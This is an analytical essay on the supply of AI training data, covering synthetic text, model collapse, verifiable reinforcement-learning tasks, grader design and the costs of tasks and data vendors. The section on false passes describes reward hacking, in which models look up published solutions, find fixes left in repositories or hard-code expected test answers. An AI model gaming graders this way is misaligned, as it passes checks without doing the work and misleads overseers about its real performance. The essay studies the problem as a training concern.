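| An ensemble of such models | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

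The often-quoted figure of 5.17 is therefore a projection. The team achieved 3.75, using five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but distillation reduces the amount. The team had an ensemble of eight smaller models write text, then trained a single model, the same size as one of the eight, on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

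The team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found roughly the same gain, which is some evidence that the gain does not shrink as the amount of text grows. But the stock of distinct, usable web text is about 60,000 times larger, and nobody has shown that the trend continues to that size.

The compute needed for training is also a serious obstacle. Under the Chinchilla rule, 200 million tokens call for a model with 10 million parameters, whereas the five-model ensemble had 7 billion in total. If each of its models made 16 passes over the data, as the team's rule of thumb suggests, training took about 11,000 times the compute of the Chinchilla run. Applying the same multiple to 100 trillion tokens gives about 3 × 10³¹ operations, more than 600 times the compute of a Chinchilla-style run large enough to use the whole effective stock. Kim and colleagues estimate that pretraining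 compute grows by a factor of 4 a year, and at that rate an increase of this size would take nearly five years. Smaller gains need much less compute. The single model that achieved 2.09 times used about a tenth as much as the ensemble.

They also reported a much larger gain, 17.5 times, from further training of an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. However, the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original training settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, so part of the reported gain came from better tuning.

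*NanoGPT Slowrun* (qlabs.sh, 2026) reports the largest claimed gain for training from scratch, a tenfold one. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched the performance a standard model would need 1 billion tokens to reach. This is the company's own claim, and the experiment used even less text than Kim and colleagues started with.

Other follow-ups have found smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random tokens in the text while training a model to predict what came next. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, lose most of their apparent advantage over ordinary models on limited text once the ordinary models have strong weight decay too.

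Time may also limit these methods. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) points out that the best recipe can require very many training steps run one after another, so a developer with a deadline may be unable to use it even with plenty of chips.

### Rewriting pages and generating new ones

Developers produce most synthetic pretraining text by rephrasing or by generation from scratch. In rephrasing, they give a model a web page and ask it to rewrite the content, perhaps as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers, so the facts come mainly from the page. In generation from scratch, they give the model only a topic or an outline and ask for something like a textbook chapter, so the facts have to come from what the model learned in training.

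Rephrasing can also rescue some of the pages that filters reject, those that contain useful information in a poor form. *RePro* (2025), which trains a model to rewrite such pages faithfully, warns that synthetic text tends to be less varied than real text and can drift from it.

The best share of synthetic text depends on how much real text is available. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared mixtures of synthetic text and ordinary web text across several model and dataset sizes. For pages rewritten in a high-quality style, the best share was about 30% at every size. For pages rewritten as questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones. Textbook-style text helped mainly at larger scales. These percentages are approximate because the paper tested no shares between 20% and 50%.

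The best share of rewritten text was much higher in a study with very little real text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again started with 200 million tokens and had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each page up to 32 times. The best mixes took between about three quarters and nine tenths of their training text from a stream made up almost entirely of rewrites. The share was probably higher because the alternative to another rewrite was repeating the same pages, which helps less than training on new web text.

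Rewriting each page 32 times had the same effect as having 1.48 times as much real text, and further rewrites seemed unlikely to add much. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens each, so it took about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens to match the effect of roughly 96 million additional real ones, or nearly 40 synthetic tokens for each real one. The K2-Horizon team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens may therefore extend the stock by far less than 10 trillion new tokens of human writing would.

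Arranging the synthetic text differently raised the gain. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document, with the original at the end, brought it to 1.64 times. Inserting explanations into the original page, each showing how the next part follows from what came before, brought it to 1.80 times. These gains also added to those from ensembles, so the methods can partly be combined.

### Model collapse

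The main argument against relying on synthetic text is the risk of model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues made widely known in 2024. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data over successive generations of models.

Rare facts can disappear when models train on text written by earlier models. Suppose one document in a million mentions a fact, and each new model trains on a million documents written by the previous model. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training text, there is a 37% chance that the first synthetic collection will omit the fact, in which case no later model can learn it. The chance that the fact has disappeared rises to about 84% after ten generations. Real models may lose rare material faster, since they also make mistakes and developers often sample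 the more likely outputs.

In this example, each synthetic collection replaces the one before, so the original documents are never used again. A developer has no reason to discard them. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both replacing the real data with each generation's synthetic data and adding the synthetic data to it. Performance kept getting worse when they replaced the data, but keeping the real data avoided the collapse. If the developer in this example kept the original documents, the one with the rare fact would still be in the collection after ten generations.

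Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that synthetic text helps. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on real data plus a growing amount of synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. It also notes that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures. A model that stops improving is a much milder failure than one that becomes useless.

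The experiments with rewritten text don't show either problem at the scales tested. Both studies by Kim and colleagues mixed synthetic text with the original, and loss on real web text fell. Even a model trained partly on the output of another model of the same size outperformed that model. But these experiments covered only one round of generation. The greater risk for a developer may be unlabelled synthetic text in web crawls, because nobody has chosen its share or checked its quality.

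### What new information synthetic text can carry

A rewrite can't contain more information about the world than the original page and the model that rewrote it combined. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory under which processing data can't add information about its source. The theorem seems to imply that a model can't learn anything from text generated from its own training data.

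Most of the published gains don't show how far a fixed stock of text can be stretched, because the model that wrote the synthetic text had been trained on far more data than the model that learned from it. In the megadocs study, Llama 3 wrote the synthetic text, and its 15 trillion training tokens were some 75,000 times the study's 200 million. Some of the benefit could come from what Llama had learned from its own training data. That would help a small developer but not a frontier one that has already used most of the available text.

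Kim and colleagues give several reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation. When they made the learning model five times larger, and so closer in ability to Llama, the synthetic text helped it more. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved its recall of facts by training on its own rewrites.

This is compatible with the theorem, which limits how much information the text contains, not how much of it a model learns. Suppose one page says that a town's mayor resigned in the year its bridge opened, and another says that the bridge opened in 1932. A synthetic page can state that the mayor resigned in 1932. The two pages already imply this, but a model might not work it out while learning to predict them. If no page names the mayor's successor, rewriting the pages will not supply the name.

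Synthetic text can add to the quantity of text and sometimes improve its quality, but it does little to fill gaps in coverage. New information has to come from outside the collection, for example from people, measurements, or a program that checks whether a model's answer is right.

### How many years the gains buy

A method that makes each token k times as useful has the same effect on the forecast as a stock k times larger. If demand grows by a factor of g each year, the method delays the date when the stock runs out by ln(k)/ln(g) years. The table uses the two growth rates from the earlier forecast.

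| Gain | Example | Delay at 2.4 times a year | Delay at 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Hiding random tokens | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| 1.8 times | Explanations inserted into pages | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| 3.75 times | Five-model ensemble | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 5 times | About the estimated limit for ensembles | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 times | The Slowrun claim | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |

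At the slower growth rate, a fivefold gain would move the date from spring 2028 to spring 2030, and a tenfold gain would move it to around the end of 2030. At the faster rate, a fivefold gain would move the date from early 2027 to spring 2028, and a tenfold gain would move it to autumn 2028.

The gains from ensembles can be added to the existing forecast because Kim and colleagues measured them against a baseline that already repeated its text. A gain measured against a single pass through the text would partly overlap with the repetition already included in the 300 trillion figure. If a tenfold gain overlapped completely, only a factor of about 3.3 would be new, which would add 1.4 years at the slower rate.

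These delays hold only if the methods work as well on trillions of tokens as on millions, and if developers can afford them. Each delay also comes from a one-time gain. To put off the date indefinitely, developers would have to keep finding improvements as fast as demand grows, which at the slower rate means another tenfold gain every 2.6 years.

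## What makes a task checkable and useful for training

A program that checks a model's answers can add new information about the world, which rewriting old text cannot do. A task provides that information only if the grader accepts the right attempts and the model succeeds at some attempts and fails at others. In a large collection of tasks, the number that meet both requirements may be far smaller than the total.

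### A prompt, a starting state and a grader

A verifiable task consists of a prompt, a grader and a starting state, which is the situation in which every rollout begins. *UI-Mate* (2026), a technical report from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on training a model to operate computers, adds a condition that every such task must meet. If R is the grader, S₀ the starting state and S\* the state that a reference solution leaves behind, then:

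R(S₀) = 0 and R(S\*) = 1

A grader that accepts the starting state rewards a model for doing nothing. If the grader rejects the reference solution, either the grader or the solution is wrong, and the developer has no evidence that any attempt could pass. (An unsolved mathematical problem written for a proof checker is an exception. Its grader can be sound even though nobody has a reference solution, but the developer may be paying for rollouts that can never succeed.)

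A grader can meet this condition and still be wrong, because the condition tests it on only two results and a model can produce thousands of others. For example, if the task is to sort a customer list by surname and the grader checks only that the file has changed, it will reject the untouched file and accept the sorted one, but it will also accept an empty file. When the Tencent team used a language model to audit graders that already met the condition, about 18% didn't match their instructions. Of the faults, 40% were overly strict checks, 23% were checks that tested nothing meaningful, and 19% were checks applied to the wrong thing.

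The team looks for such faults by running each grader on two more results. The grader should fail a plausible but wrong result, such as a list sorted by first name, and pass a correct result that differs from the reference, such as a list in which two customers with the same surname have swapped places.

### Tasks from mathematics, code and office software

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives a small mathematical example. The prompt contains a grid of numbers, and the task is to find the lowest total along any path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down.

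```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

The starting state is an empty answer. A model that always steps to the smaller neighbouring number gets 2 + 5 + 1 + 6 + 2 + 7 + 2 = 25. The path with the lowest total goes down the left side and along the bottom, which gives 2 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 7 + 2 = 24. The grader calculates 24 with a standard algorithm and compares it with the model's answer, so it rejects an empty answer and 25. It checks only the final number, so a lucky guess of 24 also passes.

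SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects, is a common source of examples for code. According to Epoch AI, the model receives a description of the issue and the code as it was before a developer fixed it. The grader then runs two sets of tests, both of which the developer's fix passes. The tests in the first set failed before the fix, so leaving the code unchanged fails them. The tests in the second set passed before the fix and should still pass, so they can catch a repair that breaks another feature.

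Barber and Denain give the example of a model that must make a pivot table (a summary table) of revenue by region in a copy of Excel. The model starts with a workbook of raw sales data, and a grader compares the model's table with a reference. The comparison is tricky to get right because many different tables would be correct. If the grader requires the same cells in the same places, it will reject a table that lists the regions in another order. But if it only checks that there is a pivot table, it will accept one that counts orders instead of adding up revenue.

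### False passes, false fails and reward hacking

A task is checkable if some procedure can decide whether an attempt succeeded. To be useful for training, that procedure must also take few enough resources to run on every rollout, and its grades must match what the prompt asked for. Many tasks are much easier to check than to solve. He and colleagues give the example of Sudoku, where a puzzle can be hard to solve but a completed grid is simple to check. Grading correctly is the harder requirement, and the Tencent team considers it the main limit on producing verifiable tasks at scale.

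A grader can be wrong in two ways. In a false pass, it accepts an attempt that didn't do the task, and training makes that behaviour more likely. In a false fail, it rejects a correct attempt, and training discourages something the model should have learned. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests for code are prone to false fails because contributors write them to confirm one particular change. A test may require a function name that the issue never mentioned.

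False passes do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts. If the model solves the task half the time, only about 1 in 50 of the accepted attempts is wrong. If the model solves it 2% of the time, nearly half of them are wrong. A grader that is good enough for easy tasks could therefore be useless for the hard tasks that developers are short of.

Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task. Training reinforces the method, so false passes that were occasional become frequent. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. One described models searching for a published solution, or finding the fix in later versions of the code that the developer had left in the repository. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) points out that a program can also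 pass its tests by hard-coding the expected answers.

Once the shortcut has spread, every rollout may pass, and the task no longer trains the intended skill. The developer can't use the task again until someone repairs the grader, which one start-up founder said takes many rounds. A more capable model may also find holes that an earlier one missed, so a task that worked for one generation may need repair for the next. However, Barber and Denain report that models became better at avoiding reward hacking over the year before their interviews, though it remained a top concern.

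### Badly designed code, essays and laboratory claims

Code can pass every test and still be badly designed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes.

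Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so their passes were false. Others worked, as the tests indicated, but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which the tests didn't measure. False fails looked rarer. Only 1 of 27 issues had a change that failed the tests but that the maintainers approved, though the sample was small and came from a benchmark already screened for overly strict tests.

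METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The result suggests that a model trained only with tests can learn to write code that works without learning to write code that others want to maintain.

An essay needs a different kind of grader, often a language model that marks it against a rubric, or list of criteria. Suppose the prompt asks why the Roman Republic fell, and the rubric requires three causes, evidence for each, and a reply to one objection. A blank page fails and a good essay passes, so the task meets the formal condition, and marking takes little effort. But an essay could also satisfy the rubric with trivial causes, or with invented evidence if the judge doesn't check it. Training would then reward essays that satisfy the judge even when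 they are poor. Rubrics are safer when each criterion is a question of plain fact, such as whether a medical summary mentions the patient's penicillin allergy.

A laboratory experiment can show whether an enzyme still works at 80 degrees, often more reliably than a judge can mark an essay, but it takes much longer. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 such tasks with 64 rollouts each, which makes 640,000 attempts to grade. A program that graded one attempt per second would finish in about a week on a single computer, but a laboratory that could run 1,000 week-long experiments at a time would take more than 12 years.

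A developer could avoid the wait by asking the model to predict the results of past experiments, or by using a simulation. The supply of past experiments is finite, much like the supply of existing text. Developers can run a simulation as often as they like, but it may mark wrong answers as correct wherever it differs from reality.

### Why a model learns only from mixed results

Even a perfect grader is no use if it gives every rollout the same grade. A widely used algorithm for comparing rollouts is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, give the formula for the advantage, the number that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages a rollout:

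A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

Here r_i is the grade of rollout i (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), r̄ is the group's average grade, and s is the standard deviation of its grades. Developers add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero. If two of eight rollouts pass, r̄ is 0.25 and s is about 0.46, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.62 and each fail gets −0.54. Rarer passes get larger advantages, so if only one rollout passes, its advantage is +2.47. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero.

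The chance of a mixed group depends on the pass rate p, the share of the model's rollouts that the grader accepts, and on the number of rollouts G:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every rollout passes and the chance that every rollout fails. For 64 rollouts, pass rates of 2% and 0.1% give:

1 − 0.02^64 − 0.98^64 ≈ 73%

1 − 0.001^64 − 0.999^64 ≈ 6%

The table compares groups of 64 with groups of eight, a common size in small experiments.

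| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 rollouts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 20% | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 6% |

*DRIFT* (2026) defines medium difficulty as the range of pass rates at which at least 80% of groups contain both passes and failures, about 18% to 82%. This matches the formula for groups of eight rollouts. With groups of 64, the range would be about 2.5% to 97.5%.

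More compute can make hard tasks usable. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that a task with a 1% pass rate needs 100 rollouts on average before the results include both a pass and a fail, and 229 for a 90% chance of getting both. Dropping such tasks saves compute but keeps the model from practising on difficult problems.

Groups with identical grades are common. When Sha and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on randomly chosen problems, it learned nothing from 38% of the groups in the first ten steps. They used a smaller model's results to predict which problems would produce groups with mixed grades. Combining these predictions with a method that discards and replaces identically graded groups cut the number of rollouts by 10.6% without lowering the average score on a mathematics test. The comparison used only three runs of each method.

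### How much information one grade carries

A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Patel gives the formula for the average amount at pass rate p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail grade carries little information if the result was nearly certain. On average, a grade provides 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.14 bits at 2% and about 0.01 bits at 0.1%. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) multiply the bits per grade by the number of rollouts to get the information available from one prompt. For 64 rollouts at a 2% pass rate, the total is about 9 bits.

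With text, a token carries more information when the model didn't expect it. If the model gave the next token a probability of p, seeing that token supplies −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 0.1% supplies about 10 bits, roughly 900 times the average information from grading a guess with the same chance of being right.

Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model gets about 3 bits of information from each token of text for most of pretraining. From a 10,000-token rollout that ends in a single pass-or-fail grade, it gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less. The gap grows as tasks get longer. *Why Code, Why Now* adds that a failing grade doesn't show where a program went wrong or why.

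These figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and they don't measure how useful the information is. Ord notes that the exact wording of a hasty online comment matters little, whereas whether an attempt at a task succeeded nearly always matters. Morris and colleagues provide some evidence that a few well-chosen bits can improve a model considerably. They used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes, and raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Adjusting the same number of values through ordinary training on worked solutions raised the score to 83%.

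The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because another table in the paper lists the model's score before reinforcement learning as 88%, a baseline taken from earlier work. The model had probably also learned most of the necessary mathematics in pretraining. So the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can bring out an existing skill with very little information, but not that it can teach a large body of new knowledge with so little.

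Partial credit can provide more information than a pass/fail grade, which gives at most one bit, but each extra check is another chance for the grader to be wrong. The graders in UI-Mate's office benchmark check an average of about five results per task, such as whether the model booked the right meeting and told the right people. The larger UI-Mate model earned 77% of the available credit but fully completed only 41% of the tasks, so a pass/fail grade would have missed much of what it did correctly.

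### A stock that depends on the model

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least roughly 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested that a developer might discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

The lower limit follows from the mathematics, since tasks much below it rarely produce a mixed group, but the upper limit does not. At a 70% pass rate, almost every group of 64 is mixed and each grade still provides 0.88 bits of information. A more likely reason for discarding the task is that the model has less to gain from it than from a harder one. Developers who need a model to succeed more than 99% of the time may have to keep training it on tasks it can usually do.

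The number of useful tasks in a collection can shrink even when the collection stays the same size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 1,000 tasks. The model passes 300 of them more than 70% of the time and almost never passes another 300, which leaves 400 in the useful range. Training then raises the pass rate on 350 of those 400 above 70%, and the model's general improvement brings 100 of the hardest tasks into the useful range. The developer now has 150 useful tasks out of the same 1,000.

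One interviewee suggested including some tasks with a 0% pass rate, because the model may become able to learn from them after some training. But *XRPO* (2025) reports that hard prompts often stay at zero, and tries to produce a first success by giving the model other problems with their solutions. A task with no successes may also be impossible, so one founder would accept it only if a person had solved it without seeing the answer.

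Text has no comparable threshold, because a model can learn from a page without first succeeding at anything. Text loses value as a model learns to predict it, and Patel notes that much of what remains late in pretraining is unpredictable detail, such as a stranger's favourite colour. But researchers can estimate the number of tokens on the web without choosing a model, as Villalobos and colleagues did. A count of useful tasks depends on which model will attempt them, how many rollouts the developer can run, and how many of the graders work. DePue's warning that hard tasks are running out is therefore about tasks that are hard for today's best models. A weaker model could still learn from the same collection for a long time.

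## How many tasks reinforcement learning needs and what they cost

The number of useful tasks depends on the model, so researchers usually estimate demand from compute. The best-known estimate comes from Mechanize, which sells such tasks. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) calculated that one very large training run would need enough tasks to take people about 10,000 years in total.

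### The 10,000-year estimate

They started from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. By their count, DeepSeek trained it on about 600,000 mathematics problems, and they assumed that a person would spend five minutes on each:

600,000 problems × 5 minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years

These are years of 24-hour days. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years.

Barnett and colleagues estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10²³ operations, and that pretraining a frontier model in mid-2025 took roughly a thousand times as many. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and reused each task as often as DeepSeek did, it would need a thousand times as many tasks as DeepSeek. That is 600 million tasks, or about 6,000 years of work. They rounded this up to 10,000 years and said that only the order of magnitude is likely to be right.

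Typing out the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about as long. Its 300 billion tokens are about 240 billion words, which would take one person about 11,400 years to type non-stop at 40 words a minute. But people had already written that text for their own reasons, whereas someone still has to make most of the tasks.

Five minutes per problem is a guess. If the average were 30 minutes, the total would be 34,000 years, though the developer would still need 600 million problems.

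Mechanize's figure for R1's compute may also be too high. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, a companion model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The underlying model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so 3.75% is about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of Mechanize's figure. If DeepSeek used the same problems for both models, this lower figure raises the estimate to nearly 30,000 years.

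The assumption that matters most is that the compute spent on each task stays in proportion to the time a person would need. The number of tasks in a training run depends on four things:

tasks = total compute ÷ (compute per token × tokens per rollout × rollouts per task × passes through the tasks)

Longer rollouts therefore mean fewer tasks for the same compute. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, another essay from Mechanize (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), cites Epoch AI's finding that rollout length was growing fivefold a year. If a developer used ten times the compute and its rollouts became five times as long, it would need only twice as many tasks. But each task would have to be longer and harder, so it would probably cost more to make.

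### From years of work to tasks and dollars

Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours. The number of tasks in that time, and their total cost, depend on how long each task is. The table uses the range of $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain heard in their interviews, published in January 2026.

| Length of each task | Number of tasks | Cost at $200 each | Cost at $1,000 each | Cost at $2,000 each |
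|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.05 billion | $210 billion | $1.05 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 8 hours | 11 million | $2.2 billion | $11 billion | $22 billion |

No developer could pay these prices for a billion short problems, so developers would have to find existing ones or generate them. The largest companies could probably afford $11 billion for eleven million long tasks, but that is far more tasks than they are known to use. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Eleven million is about 450 times as many.

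A price of $1,000 is also probably too low for an eight-hour task. Suppose one expert spends eight hours writing a reference solution, a second spends eight hours solving the task without seeing it, and writing and testing the prompt and grader takes another eight. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, those 24 hours cost $2,400. At the $400 an hour that recruiters were advertising for civil rights lawyers in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), they would cost $9,600.

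The developer also pays the company that finds and manages the experts. *The AI "Data Factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Zhidongxi, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says that Mercor, one of the largest of these companies, pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that ratio, the developer would pay $3,600 and $14,400 for the two tasks, and between $40 billion and $158 billion for 11 million such tasks. The upper figure is extreme, since few tasks need an expert at the highest advertised rate. Tasks built from existing work, such as a bug fix with its tests, can cost much less because they already have a solution.

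### What developers pay for tasks and environments

One founder told Barber and Denain that a single task could cost $20,000, but that this was rare. Such prices came up for especially complex software engineering tasks.

Environments cost extra. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned figures around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Developers can spread this cost over many tasks, because one copied application may support hundreds of them. With 300 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds about $67 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 copy adds $1,000. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT Agent, and that developers reuse these copies for later models. A copy can therefore stay useful longer than its original tasks, because developers can add harder tasks to the same site.

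Prices also depend on whether the vendor can sell the same product to others. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Supplying another copy of a finished task costs a vendor almost nothing. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that the data company Micro1 earns a gross margin of 80% to 90% on data that it can sell to several customers. Non-exclusive tasks are cheaper for each developer, but they give no developer an advantage over others that buy the same tasks.

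Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to making more tasks. One founder said that finding experts was not especially hard, but managing them and checking their work was. A researcher worried about contractors using language models to do work they were supposed to do themselves. Another said that many website copies were so full of bugs that they were useless for training. One company's revenue was limited by how fast it could produce good enough tasks, which suggests that buyers wanted more than it could supply.

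According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, vendors also spend heavily on raw material in the form of companies' private code repositories, which contain real bugs and their fixes. Kourabi and Patel believe demand is so strong that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups for their code. These repositories are finite, like public text, and the best ones will presumably become more expensive as buyers use them up.

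### The compute spent on each task

Erdil and colleagues argue that developers should pay more for each task because a bad one wastes expensive compute. They valued compute at what a developer could earn by selling it. In August 2025, xAI charged $15 per million tokens of output from its Grok 4 model. They said that rollouts on frontier tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens, and they expected half a million within a year. With 64 rollouts per task, the cost is:

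500,000 tokens × 64 rollouts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task in one training run

They assumed a developer would use each task five times across research and final training runs, which brings the total to $2,400. A developer saves little by paying only $100 for a task if the task is poor and wastes the $2,400.

The result depends heavily on its inputs. It falls to $480 with rollouts of 100,000 tokens, and it would also be lower for a developer with spare chips it couldn't rent out, because the developer would value that compute at less than the selling price. Still, for the longest tasks, compute can cost more than the task itself.

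From this, Erdil and colleagues predict that spending on tasks and compute will rise in proportion. A simple formula from economics shows when that would happen. Suppose a model's performance depends on spending on tasks (T) and on compute (C) like this:

performance = T^a × C^b

A developer should then spend a/(a + b) of its budget on tasks, however large the budget is, so spending on tasks and compute grows at the same rate. If a is 1 and b is 4, the share for tasks is 20%. But if a developer can easily use extra compute in place of extra tasks, that share could shrink as tasks become more expensive. Whether compute can replace tasks in this way depends on how well models learn from tasks they have already practised.

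The prediction also included a price of a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, Barber and Denain reported a range that was mostly below that.

### Spending on training data

According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the following year. They compare this with OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. If each task cost $1,000, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, with nothing left for the environments.

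DePue puts total spending on outside data companies at roughly $7 billion a year, without giving a source. Reported revenues make this plausible. Zhidongxi says Mercor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion by June 2026. Inc. Russia reports revenue of over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1, and Kourabi and Patel believe Surge's is close to $1 billion. Together these four companies take in about $4.5 billion a year, and they have many smaller competitors.

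Much less than that is spent on verifiable tasks. The four companies also sell human ratings of models' answers and other data, and some of their customers don't build frontier models. Annual rates can also overstate revenue, because they are calculated by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. Mercor's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models.

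Chinese developers are a smaller part of the market. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, an article in Forbes's Bosnian edition, cites industry sources who estimate that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. ChinaTalk gives a similar total and says that only part of it pays for environments.

DePue forecasts spending of more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require growth of 94% a year from $7 billion in 2026. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier, and if total spending grew at that rate, it would reach about $58 billion by 2030. DePue expects more because he thinks developers will invest as much in data as in compute. The economic formula above doesn't support that assumption, because it implies that data's share stays constant but not that it equals compute's share.

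Investors are also betting on growth, but Mercor's valuation is weak evidence about foundation-model developers' future demand for tasks. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that the company raised the money in November at a valuation of $20 billion. According to Zhidongxi, Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from these developers by 2030.

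### Learning more from fewer tasks

Some experiments suggest that a developer might need far fewer tasks than Mechanize estimates. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem, repeated many times. Its score on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

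The model can't have learned that much mathematics from one problem. One of the problems that worked well was about wind pressure on a sail, and its answer key was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7). Before training, the model could already do every step except the last with high probability. Wang and colleagues found that some of the gains came from the model learning to format its answers correctly. They also raised the score by 27.4 points using only training that encouraged more varied output and ignored whether the answers were correct. As in Morris and colleagues' experiment, the training mainly brought out an ability that the model already had. The result is weak evidence of how many tasks a frontier model would need to learn something new.

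Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested repetition more directly in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They kept the total amount of training the same but varied the number of different mathematics problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance compared with using many more problems once each. When they used each problem 100 times, the model overfitted.

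Repeated text loses its value much sooner than repeated tasks do, typically after four or five passes. A likely reason is that a repeated task produces new rollouts, with new mistakes and sometimes new solutions, while a repeated page is always the same. If 25-fold reuse also worked for eight-hour tasks, 440,000 tasks could replace 11 million, at a cost of $440 million instead of $11 billion. However, Mechanize's estimate already includes some of that saving, because it assumes developers reuse tasks as much as DeepSeek did.

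Tan and colleagues also fitted a formula for how a model's failure rate L falls as the number of training problems D grows:

L = c × D^(−k)

The constant c and the exponent k depend on the model. Larger models have a higher k, so they learn more from each problem, but the advantage starts to level off above 32 billion parameters. This relationship is the closest equivalent to a Chinchilla rule for tasks, and it supports DePue's premise that steady progress takes ever larger multiples of data. For example, if k were 0.2 (a hypothetical value), halving the failure rate would take 32 times as many problems.

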